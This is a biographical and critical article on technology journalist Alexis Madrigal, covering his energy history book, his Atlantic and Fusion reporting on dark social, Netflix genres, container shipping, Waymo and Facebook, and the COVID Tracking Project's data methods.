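# Alexis Madrigal: a career in technology journalism, from Wired to The Atlantic and KQED's Forum

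## Who is Alexis Madrigal, and how did he start out?

Alexis Madrigal (born 1982) is an American journalist who covers technology, science and their history. He works in Oakland, California, and co-hosts *Forum*, a live weekday call-in programme on KQED, the public radio and television station in San Francisco. His two books are *Powering the Dream* (2011), a history of green technology in the United States, and *The Pacific Circuit* (2025), about Oakland and the container trade. In 2020 he co-founded the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled pandemic data from the US states.

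KQED gave most of the dates below when it announced his appointment in 2021.

| Years | Where | Work |
|---|---|---|
| to 2004 | Harvard University | Bachelor's degree |
| 2007–2010 | Wired.com | Staff writer on science and energy |
| 2010–2014 | The Atlantic | Senior editor; launched the technology channel |
| 2014–2017 | Fusion, Univision's television channel and website | Editor-in-chief |
| 2017–2021 | The Atlantic | Staff writer, then contributing writer |
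| from 21 June 2021 | KQED | Co-host of *Forum*: Madrigal takes the 9 a.m. hour, Mina Kim the 10 a.m. hour |

Madrigal was born in Mexico City and moved to Los Angeles at age three. He later grew up in rural Washington State, according to *About Alexis Madrigal*, the biography on his website. Neither that biography nor KQED's announcement names the subject of his degree or any job he held in the three years between his graduation and his start at Wired.com.

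Madrigal joined Wired.com in time for a boom in green energy. He told Print in *The Promise of Tomorrow* that in 2007 he was reporting on the Bay Area venture capitalists who were investing in it, and that everyone seemed interested. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling had remarked that green would never be sexier than it was then. Madrigal thought Sterling was right but "was smitten nonetheless".

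Madrigal's reporting led him into the history of renewable energy. He told Grist (2011), an environmental news site, that he kept hearing half-legendary stories about earlier projects. The first was about Luz, a company that had built huge solar plants in the Mojave Desert during the Reagan administration. Madrigal had grown up thinking of solar power as photovoltaics, the panels that turn light directly into current, and could not understand why nobody had told him about the desert plants. He began searching old patents and found wave motors. Then he came across *Power from the Wind*, a 1940s account of the first megawatt-scale wind turbine, and decided to track down the people behind such machines and tell their stories.

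### The argument of *Powering the Dream*

Da Capo Press published *Powering the Dream* on 29 March 2011, less than three weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident began. The publisher describes it on Hachette Book Group's page for the book as "half compendium of lost opportunities, half hopeful look toward the future". Madrigal was also critical of environmentalism. He told O'Neil (2011), in an interview for the Carnegie Council, that the movement had organised itself around stopping things, and that he wanted to add the "shadow history" of the entrepreneurs who had tried to build renewable energy.

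*Powering the Dream* argues that many of the green technologies Americans dropped had worked. In her review of the book, the biologist Cornelissen-Guillaume wrote that they offered real alternatives and failed because they lacked money or scale, not technical sophistication. Madrigal explained most fully how this happens in a later part of the Grist interview. When oil and gas are expensive, producers spend their profits on drilling and refining until they have built too much capacity. The price then collapses, which wipes out whatever had begun to compete with them. People buy houses, cars and heating systems that make sense only at the low price, which makes it hard for a new technology to enter the market. Madrigal had experienced this dependence himself. He told O'Neil that as a young man in Washington State he drove about fifty miles a day, and that the price of petrol mattered a great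 deal because his family didn't have much money.

Madrigal argues that beliefs about the future also matter, because they determine what gets funded. In the 1970s American forecasters expected electricity demand to grow by 6 or 7 per cent a year. At 7 per cent, demand doubles roughly every ten years. Madrigal told Grist that anyone who accepted that projection could hardly take wind or solar seriously, because only nuclear reactors, and eventually breeder reactors that make their own fuel, looked big enough. Americans ended up using about half as much electricity as forecast. General Electric had also sold reactors far below cost, which gave the impression of a price breakthrough, and President Johnson announced one in a 1964 speech. In Boing Boing's *Read This* (2011), another energy writer said this history of ideas was the real reason to read the book and that the machines on their own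 were trivia.

### Electric taxis

The Electrobat, a 4,400-pound battery car with an adapted ship's motor, began running in Philadelphia in 1894, according to Grist's retelling of an article by Madrigal in The Atlantic. Its makers, Morris and Salom, brought it to New York and ran it as a cab. They set up a battery-swapping station in a former ice-skating rink on Broadway, where an overhead crane removed each spent 1,250-pound battery and workers put in a fresh one, according to National Geographic's *The forgotten history of New York's first electric taxi fleet*. About 38 per cent of the cars Americans bought in 1900 were electric (1,575 of 4,192), according to Jalopnik's *How A New York Taxi Company Killed The Electric Car In 1900*.

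The Electric Vehicle Company meant to operate fleets of cabs in several cities and had no plans for private owners. It managed its vehicles badly, trained its drivers poorly and lost money everywhere outside New York. "The technology was the part that worked," Madrigal told Grist. "The business is what failed." Because the failure was so public, he added, people concluded that electric cars would never work.

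Historians of the car had long held the opposite. James Flink thought the electric vehicle had no chance against a technically superior petrol engine, and Richard Schallenberg concluded that the company had chosen the wrong technology. Some of Madrigal's own evidence supports them, because he attributes the petrol car's appeal partly to a technical advantage, its range. It could leave the city, and the bicycle craze of the 1890s had already given people a taste for going where they liked. Kirkus Reviews highlighted this argument in its review of *Powering the Dream*, including the detail that bicycle repair shops became car repair shops. A battery weighing more than half a ton was practical for a cab that returned to a central garage, but not for a family touring the countryside. The case shows that an electric fleet was possible in a city in 1900, but it is weaker evidence that better management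 would have led Americans to own electric cars.

### Solar water heaters

Madrigal's mechanism fits the history of solar water heaters more closely. In the 1920s the Day and Night company sold so many of them in California that it twice had to move to larger premises, according to the AlterNet review that Haase (2011) reposted. Then drillers found natural gas in southern California, the gas companies built bigger plants and merged, and gas became the cheaper way to heat water. Elsewhere solar heaters competed with electric ones, which ran mostly on power from coal. An electric heater cost less to buy and install than a solar one but more to run. Property developers chose electric because they paid for the heater, while the people who bought their houses paid the electricity bills.

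The solar heater need not have been a bad machine. It later did well abroad, with large expansions in Turkey, the European Union and China, and by 2007 China's production was 160 times that of the United States. Madrigal calls it a "dim memory" in the country that had developed it. The Green Skeptic, reviewing *Powering the Dream* (2011), thought that line could have ended many of the book's chapters.

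### Luz

The engineer Arnold Goldman founded Luz in 1979 with an American investor, Newton Becker, and a French textile manufacturer, Patrick Francois. Between 1984 and 1991 the company built nine plants in the Mojave that used mirrors to concentrate the sun's heat and generate electricity. Their combined capacity was 354 megawatts, and they produced 90 per cent of the world's solar power, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Unbind Solar Energy From Washington's Red Tape*. Costs fell as the company learned, from $5,979 per kilowatt of capacity for the first plant to $3,011 for the ninth, according to P2 InfoHouse's *Solar and Photovoltaic*.

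The Los Angeles Times' *How Sun Failed to Shine on Solar Firm's Dreams* (1991) describes in detail what went wrong at Luz. The company had to sell each plant to pay for the next, and its investors depended on a federal tax credit that Congress came to renew one year at a time. So every year Luz lobbied for the credit, hurried through site approval, raised the money and tried to finish building by New Year's Eve. In December 1989 Congress extended the credit for only nine months, which left Luz seven and a half months to build a $280 million plant. Luz finished in time, but Becker estimated that overtime and other rush measures cost $30 million, two-thirds of the company's remaining capital. Meanwhile, California's governors vetoed the renewal of a property-tax exemption for solar plants. Governor Pete Wilson signed a compromise in May 1991, but investors had already lost confidence. Luz ran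 out of money in July and filed for bankruptcy in November.

According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Powering the Dream*, Madrigal wrote that the late passage of the California tax bill drove Luz, a thriving company, into bankruptcy. That is true of Luz's last few months, but its trouble began earlier, because the price of natural gas had dropped to a fifth of its 1981 level. In 1990, Southern California Edison, which bought Luz's power, was making electricity from fossil fuels for about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the plant Luz built that year needed 8 cents. Luz expected its next generation of plants to reach 6.5 cents, which would still have been too much. Charles Imbrecht, who chaired the California Energy Commission and considered himself a supporter, called the collapse "fundamentally a business failure" and faulted Luz for keeping no ownership in the plants it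 built. Becker answered that Luz had always wanted to keep a share but never had the cash.

The disagreement is over what to include in the price of gas. Becker argued that fossil fuel producers enjoyed hidden subsidies, mainly because they did not pay for the damage from their pollution. Madrigal agrees. In the interview with Print, he compared the fossil fuel industries to children who work over the summer and feel rich because their parents cover their living costs. On that view, 5.5 cents was never the true cost, and the tax credit made up only part of the difference. A spokesman for the gas suppliers called Becker's estimate of the subsidy "absurd".

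### Putnam's turbine and failing well

Madrigal's favourite of the inventors he has written about is Palmer Putnam, who ruined his family's publishing firm and then, bankrupt on Cape Cod, wondered whether the wind could cut his electricity bill. Putnam won over wealthy backers, engineers from leading universities and Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser. In 1941 his team completed a turbine in Vermont with a capacity of 1.25 megawatts, about ten times that of any earlier machine. They had calculated the stresses by hand and, with war approaching, ordered the heavy parts before finishing the design. A bearing failed, and wartime shortages left the turbine idle for a couple of years. In 1945, soon after it restarted, it lost a blade.

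Madrigal admires Putnam and his colleagues for publishing their findings in the book he came across some sixty years later. Their example led him to argue, in an interview with Grist, that companies that take public money for energy research should hand over data on what worked and what did not, so that the country builds up "a library of failure and success". Without such data, nobody knew why many of the American wind companies of the 1980s had collapsed.

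Madrigal held up Denmark as a model. California generated almost 90 per cent of the world's wind electricity in 1985 but then lost its lead. Danish manufacturers had to show reliability to get government support, so they built slower, sturdier machines. They also worked closely with researchers. When the Danish industry slumped, government funding kept experienced people employed, which preserved knowledge they had never written down. This is the most practical part of the book, and it relies less on guesses about what might have happened than the taxi story does.

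### How reviewers received it

Reviewers liked the book's stories. Kirkus Reviews called it "eye-opening micro-histories" and a well-told cautionary tale. New York Journal of Books found it far from dull but complained that its roughly chronological order scatters each energy source over several chapters, so readers following wind or solar have to flip back and forth. Reviewers differed on how scholarly it was. In the extracts on AbeBooks, which were plainly chosen for their praise, PopMatters called it "not particularly scholarly", while another reviewer noted that the index and the bibliography each run to more than twenty pages. Madrigal found the chapter on wave motors the most interesting. It describes the dozens of Californians who tried to draw electricity from the ocean around 1900, a history he told Print nobody had researched rigorously before.

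Madrigal sharply criticises "appropriate technology", the 1970s movement for small, local tools that would free people from large systems. He argues that individual self-sufficiency will not solve climate change and that people have to organise politically. The reviewer for *Conservation*, whose own *Whole Earth Catalog* had promoted the movement, called this the best critique of it he had seen.

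### Solar and wind since 2011

Madrigal wrote that "cheap things win, so clean energy has to get cheaper". Clean energy did get cheaper, but not at Ivanpah, the plant he was watching in 2011. BrightSource, the successor to Luz, was then building this field of mirrors on 4,000 acres of the Mojave, despite objections about a few dozen desert tortoises. Google had invested $170 million. Madrigal told O'Neil that the plant was a milestone, and that developers needed projects of this size to bring the price down. According to VerdeXchange's *The solar stupidity is blinding*, the utility PG&E now pays $134 and $137 per megawatt-hour for power from two of Ivanpah's towers, while new solar farms deliver power for as little as $38, or $50 with batteries. The lower figure equals 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half of what Luz needed in 1990, even before adjusting for inflation.

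His prediction about photovoltaics was better. In 2011 he told Grist that materials science would produce remarkable solar panels in ten or twenty years. Wind has grown as well. According to *Latest Articles by Paul Gipe*, German wind turbines generated nearly 68 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2026 and solar panels about 41, together about half of the national total of 221.

His pessimism about American policy has held up. He warned Grist in 2011 that the United States might build a great deal of green technology over the next fifteen years and then stop again. According to The Mojave Project's *Transforming the Desert*, applications for large solar projects rose sharply after the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, but the second Trump administration then turned against solar and wind, leaving some projects on hold and others that will never go ahead. The Mojave Project still expects new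 solar and wind to stay cheaper than the cheapest fossil fuel without subsidies. Luz never had that advantage, so if the forecast is right, losing a tax credit should do less damage now than it did in 1991.

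## What did he do at The Atlantic and Fusion?

In 2010 The Atlantic hired Madrigal to start a technology channel on its website, intended to rank alongside Politics and Culture. Adweek's *Wired.com's Madrigal Moves to TheAtlantic.com to Lead New Technology Channel* quoted Bob Cohn, the site's editorial director and a former executive editor of Wired, who praised Madrigal's "journalistic experience, blogging savvy, and entrepreneurial spirit". Madrigal wrote on his Tumblr blog that he would run the site's technology coverage and do some work for the magazine, according to Adweek's *Former Wired.com Writer Madrigal Joins TheAtlantic.com as Senior Editor*. Much of his writing at The Atlantic was about where technology, social movements and ideas meet. In 2014 he told The New York Times that he would probably focus on that intersection in his next job, as Talking Biz News reported.

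In July 2014 he became deputy editor of The Atlantic's website, a new post in which he also oversaw social media and newsletters, according to Adweek's *The Atlantic Names Alexis Madrigal Deputy Editor of TheAtlantic.com*. He left less than four months later.

Two articles from these years show how he worked. Both start from a small technical fact about websites. In both, the count is more reliable than the conclusion he drew from it.

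### "Dark Social"

In *Dark Social*, Madrigal (2012) argued that most of the visitors whom analytics programs filed under "direct" or "typed/bookmarked" had clicked on a link that somebody had sent them. When a reader follows a link from Facebook to a news site, the browser usually passes on the address of the page the reader came from, known as the referrer. Links in email programs, instant messages and some mobile apps send no referrer, and neither do links from a secure website to an insecure one. Analytics programs therefore counted these visitors as if they had typed in the address.

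His evidence came from Chartbeat, a company that shows publishers their traffic in real time. Chartbeat had begun to split visitors without a referrer into two groups. Some arrived at a homepage or section page and might have typed the address. The others arrived at an article, whose address, at more than a hundred characters, was too long for anyone to type. Madrigal called this second group dark social. On the first day he saw the figures, it made up 56.5 per cent of The Atlantic's social traffic, and all the social networks together made up the other 43.5 per cent. To check whether The Atlantic was unusual, he asked Chartbeat for totals across its media sites. On those sites, dark social made up almost 69 per cent of social traffic, compared with 20 per cent for Facebook and 6 per cent for Twitter. It supplied 17.5 per cent of all referrals, compared with 21.5 per cent for search.

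Madrigal concluded that Facebook and its rivals had only given structure to a social web that already existed. People had been able to send each other links without handing over personal data. In exchange for that data, social networks gave them a way to publish and archive what they shared.

But dark social was a leftover category that held all the traffic the software could not trace. Josh Schwartz of Chartbeat told Madrigal that phones were unlikely to distort the result, because they accounted for only about 4 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of visits had Facebook's app as their referrer. The 4 per cent figure is a fair answer for 2012, but the Facebook figure proves little, because the app usually sent no referrer to count. Traffic in 2012 also cannot show how people shared links in the 1990s. Madrigal supported that historical claim with his own memories of chat rooms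 and email as a teenager in rural Washington, and he admitted that he had wondered whether his experience was typical.

Two years later he revised the argument in an article for Fusion, now online at Splinter as *Dark social traffic in the mobile app era*. In autumn 2013 Facebook had begun sending publishers far more readers. The Atlantic's dark traffic had jumped at about the same time, and all the increase came from mobile devices. Madrigal suspected it was coming from Facebook's app. To test this, he created a page in The Atlantic's archive where nobody would come across it, posted the link on Facebook, and told his friends to click only if they were using the app. A few visits registered as coming from Facebook and the rest as "typed/bookmarked".

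Chartbeat then found that the app left a trace in the user agent, a line of text that identifies a visitor's browser and operating system. When Chartbeat began checking it, The Atlantic's dark social fell by 40 per cent and its Facebook referrals rose by roughly the same amount. Madrigal kept his view of the web's history but dropped his 2012 advice to publishers, which was that nobody could game private sharing, so the only way to spread a story was to make it worth passing on. He now wrote, "We're all optimizing for Facebook".

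### The Netflix genres

Netflix recommended films under very narrow headings, such as Canadian Independent Road Trip Movies, and Madrigal wondered how many it had. A friend pointed out that the categories' web addresses were numbered in sequence. In *Netflix Built Its Microgenres By Staring Into The American Soul*, the radio version of his Atlantic article, Madrigal (2014) recalled trying a few addresses by hand and finding Japanese Horror Movies From The 1960s at number 10,000. He then set up a script, which took more than 20 hours to copy the titles of 76,897 categories. The system had more than 90,000 possible genres, according to Newser, but the rest had no films in them.

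The titles put a region first, then adjectives, then a noun such as "horror movies", and then any of several phrases giving the source, setting, decade, subject or age group. "Mind-bending Cult Horror Movies from the 1980s", for example, has two adjectives, a noun and a decade. Todd Yellin, the Netflix executive behind the system, said the words came from aspiring screenwriters he had paid to watch films and rate them for romance, gore, quirkiness and how fully the plot resolved. An algorithm combined their tags into genres, based largely on how many films fitted each combination.

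The count and the word order are solid results, because anyone could check them by opening the same numbered pages. Madrigal also wanted to use the list to learn about the audience, but he had much less evidence for that. "Romantic" was the most common adjective, appearing in 5,272 categories, about 7 per cent of the total. But that number depends on which films Netflix carried and how its staff tagged them, and it doesn't measure what people watched.

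The oddest result was that Raymond Burr, the star of *Perry Mason*, had more categories than any other actor. Bruce Willis came second with 17. Neither Madrigal nor Yellin could explain it. Madrigal took it as a sign that software can detect patterns in a culture that people miss, though a quirk in the tagging would produce the same result. Flavorwire's *The Problem With Netflix’s Goofy Sub-Genre Algorithms* called his assumptions and conclusions "a little dodgy" and criticised him for laughing at the genres while marvelling at the system that made them.

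### Fusion

Univision, the Spanish-language broadcaster, and Disney launched Fusion in 2013 as a television channel for young English-speaking Latinos. According to Digiday's *Why Fusion doesn’t talk down to millennials*, the channel struggled to attract them and turned to young Americans in general, with an emphasis on diversity and progressive issues. Coyle (2015) reported in *Fusion’s New Site Plans to Experiment with Digital Journalism* that the owners also wanted a website to serve as an "innovation lab" for experimenting with coverage for that audience.

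Fusion hired well-known journalists. Felix Salmon came from Reuters in April 2014, followed by Anna Holmes, the founder of Jezebel, and Jane Spencer, a founding editor of The Daily Beast. Madrigal started on 3 November as Silicon Valley bureau chief and host of a planned television show, according to Poynter (2014). "There was nowhere else I could expand my vision of the future," he told The New York Times. Kashmir Hill of Forbes and Kevin Roose of New York magazine joined his Oakland bureau.

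Fusion's new website opened in February 2015 with six sections. Its digital staff had grown to 120 within a year, but the audience-measurement company comScore found the site's traffic too small to measure, Digiday reported. A month after the relaunch, the Washington Examiner's *Fusion confusion at ABC News as millennial venture flails* described Fusion as still struggling to find an audience.

Madrigal worked at Fusion from 2014 to 2017. He became editor-in-chief in 2015, some time after the relaunch, when Spencer moved to another post, though KQED lists him in that role for the whole period. Isaac Lee, Fusion's chief executive, announced the change in a memo that Poynter published. Lee summed up Fusion's politics as "We side with the street" and wanted to reach people wherever they got their information, from Snapchat to Apple TV.

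Madrigal gave up the editorship before *Containers* came out in February 2017. He told his staff in an email that he lived 3,000 miles from most of the editorial team and had taken 16 overnight flights in a year, according to Media Moves. Dodai Stewart, his executive editor, succeeded him, and he became editor-at-large. In the email, he also mentioned new colleagues at Gizmodo Media Group, the former Gawker sites. Univision did not yet own those sites in April 2016, so he must have stepped down after that.

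Besides editing, Madrigal worked on *Real Future*, the television show Lee had promised him, about what living in the future might be like. Lee planned to broadcast it from late 2015, with Madrigal as host and Roose as executive producer. Madrigal was preparing another round of the show when he stepped down. There was also a Real Future Fair in the Bay Area.

Fusion lost $37 million in 2015 on revenue of $63.5 million, according to Bilton (2016). In April 2016 Univision bought Disney's half and put Fusion into a new group with The Onion and The Root. Nieman Lab's *Univision’s plans for the former Gawker sites* (2017) reported that by February 2017 Univision was planning a shared business operation for Fusion and the former Gawker sites. Madrigal's second article on dark social, written for Fusion.net, is now on Jezebel's website under the Splinter name.

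### *Containers*

*Containers* is an eight-part audio documentary about container shipping and the Port of Oakland. Madrigal told 99% Invisible, a podcast about design, that the idea came from a visit to a docked ship, where a Romanian captain put his cigarettes on the table and asked him, "What is your intent?" He found some of his characters through a spiral-bound directory of the Bay's maritime businesses. He called a tugboat company listed there and visited its office a few days later.

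| Episode | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | How containers supplied the Vietnam War and changed port cities |
| 2 | Two Filipino sailors on shore leave |
| 3 | Tugboats and other small firms in San Francisco Bay |
| 4 | The route coffee takes from auction to roaster |
| 5 | The ageing American merchant fleet and the sinking of the *El Faro* |
| 6 | Air pollution in West Oakland |
| 7 | Recordings that dockers made in 1979 |
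| 8 | Robots in ports, warehouses and lorries |

Before containers, hundreds of people unloaded each ship piece by piece, and one old docker told Madrigal he had learned how the world worked from the goods on the quay. A standard container can go from ship to lorry to train without anyone opening it. Madrigal compares the container to the internet protocol, which lets computers pass on a packet of data whatever is inside. Once shipping was this easy, companies could make things where labour was cheap and sell them in rich countries.

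Oakland mattered because of the Vietnam War. The container line Sea-Land grew quickly by carrying military supplies from Oakland to Cam Ranh Bay, and its ships stopped in Japan on the way back to load cheap electronics for California. Madrigal told 99% Invisible that this trade "literally reshapes the world economy" and that it all came from three cranes that still stand in the port. The project description on the website of the Online Journalism Awards, which made the series a finalist in 2017, more cautiously describes containers as a necessary part of globalisation. That claim is easier to defend, because cheap shipping would have changed little without low-wage workers to make the goods and customers to buy them.

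The third episode describes a cycle much like the one Madrigal had found in oil and gas for *Powering the Dream*. Maersk, the largest shipping company, ordered ships twice the size of its rivals', and the rivals followed. Ships soon had far more space than there was cargo to fill it. Sending a container across the Pacific had historically cost about $1,800 to $2,000, but by early 2017 a big retailer was paying $700 or $800. The industry lost an estimated $8 billion to $10 billion in 2016, and the Korean line Hanjin went bankrupt. With fewer ship calls, the tugboat companies had less work, and they merged or sold themselves to larger groups.

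The sixth episode starts from the finding that residents of West Oakland, near the port, were dying 12 to 15 years earlier than people in the wealthier hills. Air pollution from handling cargo was a large part of the reason. The episode follows Margaret Gordon, an activist who pushed the port and the state to reduce that pollution.

Fusion's *Containers* ends by rejecting the idea that automation is a fight between robots and people. "It's humans all the way down," reads the last episode's summary on the series page. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. Madrigal told 99% Invisible that the first wave of containers "wipes out so many jobs" in American coastal cities, and Fortune (2017) treated the series as a history of automation that displaced workers in huge numbers. People still drive the cranes and write the software, but they are rarely the dockworkers who lost their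 jobs, and fewer people work at the port. Flexport, a company in the shipping business, says on its website that it supported the series, but the episodes on pollution and struggling local firms suggest that this support did not soften Madrigal's coverage of the industry.

### Waymo's simulated roads

Roush reports in *Madrigal returns to The Atlantic to cover tech and business* that Madrigal returned to the magazine in 2017 to cover technology from Silicon Valley, and was by then writing a book on trade and Oakland, which became *The Pacific Circuit*. That August he published *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, based on exclusive access to Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

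He explained the method through the example of a multilane roundabout in Austin, Texas, that had given a Waymo car trouble. The company built a copy at Castle, a former air force base in California's Central Valley, where staff played other drivers and pedestrians. Engineers then recreated the drive in a simulator called Carcraft and varied it. They set a range for details such as when each car arrives and how fast it moves, and the software ran every combination. A single four-way stop produced 800 versions. Engineers looked for cases in which the simulated car got stuck or braked too hard, changed the driving software, and loaded the new version into the real cars.

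At any moment, 25,000 virtual cars were driving in Carcraft. They covered 2.5 billion miles in 2016, while the real cars covered a little over 3 million. In most of these simulations, the car didn't have to recognise objects, because engineers told it that a pedestrian was there. The virtual miles therefore tested the car's decisions much more than its perception, and comparing them with real miles makes Waymo's experience look larger than it was.

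Madrigal also cited the reports that California required on how often test drivers took over from the software. In the year to November 2016, this happened 124 times in 635,868 miles, or 0.20 times per 1,000 miles. For the year before, he gave a rate of 0.80, but his figures of 272 times in 424,331 miles work out to 0.64. The improvement was either threefold or fourfold, depending on which figure is wrong.

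He asked outsiders what they thought of Waymo. Huei Peng of the University of Michigan put it far ahead in full autonomy. Chris Gerdes of Stanford, who had been just as impressed eighteen months earlier, now thought competitors were catching up. Madrigal thought Waymo had mastered the technical skill of driving but was still working on driving as a social activity, which meant behaving "normally" and not just "legally". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in November 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after California barred its cars from freeways for entering a construction closure and trying to get around highway patrol cars.

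### Facebook and the 2016 election

Waymo had let Madrigal watch its system at work, but Facebook's was much harder to observe. *What Facebook Did to American Democracy*, which he published in The Atlantic in October 2017, was partly about this difficulty. Reporters had already covered the hoaxes, the partisan websites, the Russian accounts and Facebook's power over the news, but Madrigal argued that nobody, including himself, had put these together in time.

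His explanation starts with the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees. Facebook ranked posts by how likely the user was to like, comment on or share them, and it gave shares the most weight. Its software made these predictions from about 2,000 kinds of data. The ranking did not consider accuracy, so a false report that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump could spread widely. After late 2013, Facebook also dominated news distribution, so its ranking mattered to every publisher. Monthly Facebook interactions for the right-wing site Breitbart rose from 886,000 in January 2015 to 10 million by December.

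Here Madrigal returned to dark social, writing that The Atlantic's experiments had shown "pretty definitively" that most of it came from Facebook's app. His test in the archive had shown that the app could hide its traffic, but the only figure he had published for how much it hid was Chartbeat's 40 per cent. Chartbeat's method missed some visits, so "most" may be right, but he had not shown it.

The strongest part of the article explains why journalists missed the story. Researchers had found that a Facebook button slightly raised turnout in elections in the 2010s, mainly among young people, who lean Democratic. Madrigal himself had profiled Barack Obama's celebrated campaign technology team in 2012. The evidence suggested that social media helped Democrats, and most reporters were liberal and comfortable with that idea.

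He had less evidence on how much Facebook changed the election. One of his examples of its power, an advertising campaign against a Florida ballot measure, relied on results reported by the firm that ran the adverts. On Russia, he cited 340 million shares of posts from six pages and reasoned that all 470 pages linked to Russian operatives had probably reached billions, which assumes the other pages were reasonably popular too. None of these figures shows how many people changed their vote, and Madrigal did not claim that better reporting would have changed the result.

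As editor-in-chief of Fusion, Madrigal had also tried to follow the 2016 campaign, assigning several people to track what the candidates were doing online. They had more public posts than they could make sense of, but could not see the adverts, which Facebook showed only to the people a campaign had targeted. The writer Eli Pariser had proposed in 2011 that campaigns be required to disclose every online advert and its intended audience. With such a record for 2016, Madrigal wrote, "we'd know a lot more about what actually happened".

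## How did the COVID Tracking Project work, and what did it find?

In March 2020 Madrigal, by then a staff writer at The Atlantic again, looked for another record that nobody was publishing, the number of people the United States had tested for the new coronavirus. In The Atlantic's *How Many Americans Really Have the Coronavirus?* he complained that people kept quoting an official count of 43 cases when the country had tested fewer than 500 people. He called the number "a subtle form of misinformation". Throughout February, the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had published a tally of people tested, but it stopped updating the tally at the end of the month, when the figure stood at 472.

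On the evening of 4 March, Madrigal was cooking dinner in Oakland when his colleague Robinson Meyer phoned. Meyer asked him to imagine that they covered the Army Corps of Engineers and that Hurricane Katrina was five days away, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The two wrote a form letter to health officials, divided the states between them and spent the night searching health department websites.

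Their Atlantic article, *The Strongest Evidence Yet That America Is Botching Coronavirus Testing*, appeared on 6 March 2020. They could verify tests on only 1,895 people, about 10 per cent of whom had the virus. The count was a minimum, because several states, including Texas and New Jersey, had not said how many tests they had done. Vice President Mike Pence had promised roughly 1.5 million tests that week. South Korea had tested more than 66,650 people within a week of its first case of community transmission, meaning an infection with no known link to travel.

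Moments after the article came out, Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist whom Madrigal had met in his first year at college, emailed to ask whether they had used his spreadsheet. They had not used it. Hammerbacher had been recording the states' totals every afternoon, with notes on oddities in the data. Madrigal and Meyer's sheet covered a single point in time and was full of quotations from officials, so Hammerbacher's became the basis for a joint project. They asked for volunteers, and the first to sign up was Erin Kissane, an editor in Oregon and a friend of Meyer's, who became managing editor about a week later.

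Sources differ on the number of founders because the project came together in these stages. PBS NewsHour's *Data is key to fighting the coronavirus* credits Madrigal and Meyer, whose article started it. Washington Monthly names all four. Duryee and Miller's (2023) guide to the project's archive, *COVID Tracking Project records*, supports the longer list. It says that two separate efforts merged and that Kissane joined soon afterwards as a co-founder.

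### A day's count

Every day about a dozen volunteers opened the official websites of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories and typed the figures into a shared spreadsheet, according to the COVID Tracking Project's *Daily United States COVID-19 Testing and Outcomes Data By State* (2021). Some figures appeared only in PDF files or at press conferences, and on some days volunteers covered as many as 35 of those. They kept screenshots as a record. Two checkers then reviewed the numbers and settled ambiguities, such as how to treat a state that included deaths in its total of positive tests. A shift took about three hours, according to a student's account for NYU Journalism. The project published the results in the early evening, Eastern time, with notes on anything odd, for anyone to download.

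Software could have sped up some of this work, and the volunteers had tools for capturing data automatically. But states kept moving and redefining their figures, and a program could copy a number without detecting that its meaning had changed. The COVID Tracking Project therefore asked developers who wanted to help to learn the manual method before working on its tools.

Other volunteers contacted health departments to ask what their figures meant and to press for better ones. The project also graded each state on how much it reported. Madrigal told Washington Monthly that local reporters could use such comparisons against their own officials, for example by pointing out that 47 other states already published data on race and ethnicity.

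At first the founders mainly wanted counts of tests. They added hospitalisations and deaths, then figures on race and ethnicity with Boston University's Center for Antiracist Research, and later a dataset on nursing homes and other long-term care. The project had about 65 volunteers in late March 2020 and about 160 active ones a couple of months later. KQED later put its size at about 400 people, while *The COVID Tracking Project Archive*, from the University of California, San Francisco, gives a total of more than 800 volunteers and staff over the project's life. Foundations paid for up to 30 contractors. The Atlantic gave administrative support, but the project was otherwise independent.

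### Why the states' figures did not add up

States counted tests in three different units. Some counted specimens, such as nasal swabs, and others counted each person once, no matter how many times that person was tested. A few counted "testing encounters", which include each person at most once per day. A state that counted people seemed to be testing much less than a state that counted specimens, even if both ran the same number of tests.

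The choice of unit also changes positivity, the share of tests that come back positive. In an invented example, a state tests 1,000 people in a month, and 280 of them are care workers who take six tests each.

| Invented example | Counting people | Counting specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, one test each | 120 | 120 |
| Negative, one test each | 600 | 600 |
| Care workers, negative six times each | 280 | 1,680 |
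| Total | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Share positive | 12% | 5% |

The World Health Organization recommended positivity of 10 per cent or less as a sign of sufficient testing, according to NPR's *Scientists Warn CDC Testing Data Could Create Misleading Picture Of Pandemic* (2020). The invented state meets that threshold comfortably if it counts specimens, but not if it counts people.

Real states showed the same effect. When Oregon switched from counting people to counting tests in November 2020, its reported weekly tests more than doubled and its positivity rate fell, according to Willamette Week's *State Officials Announce Oregon Will Change How It Counts COVID-19 Test Results* (2020). For one jurisdiction, the COVID Tracking Project listed 228,661 people tested but 649,293 specimens on 7 March 2021.

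The project's national test total also combined different kinds of counts. In the early months, the volunteers used whatever figures each state provided, which usually meant adding its positive results to its negative ones. On 17 September 2020, they switched four states from counts of people to counts of specimens or encounters. This change alone raised the national total by 2,136,206 tests. The COVID Tracking Project declined to calculate positivity and warned officials against relying on it, but states used it to set travel rules and decide when to reopen.

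States also counted deaths in different ways. Some counted everyone who died after a confirmed or probable infection, while others counted death certificates that listed COVID-19. In The Atlantic's *America's Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021), Kara Schechtman and Sara Simon, who worked on the project's data quality, found that both groups of states fell short of the federal count of death certificates, and by the same amount on average, although people often said that the first method exaggerated the toll.

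### The CDC's mixed tests

In May 2020 the CDC began publishing national testing figures again. Within days Miami's public radio station WLRN reported that the agency was combining two kinds of test. Madrigal and Meyer confirmed this with the CDC and reported in The Atlantic's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020) that several states were doing the same.

A viral test shows whether someone has the virus now, while an antibody test checks the blood for signs of a past infection. Antibody tests don't measure a country's capacity to find sick people, and because doctors use them on the general population, fewer come back positive. Adding them to viral test counts makes testing look more extensive and the outbreak look smaller. Ashish Jha, then at Harvard, told The Atlantic that the mixture made both sets of results "uninterpretable".

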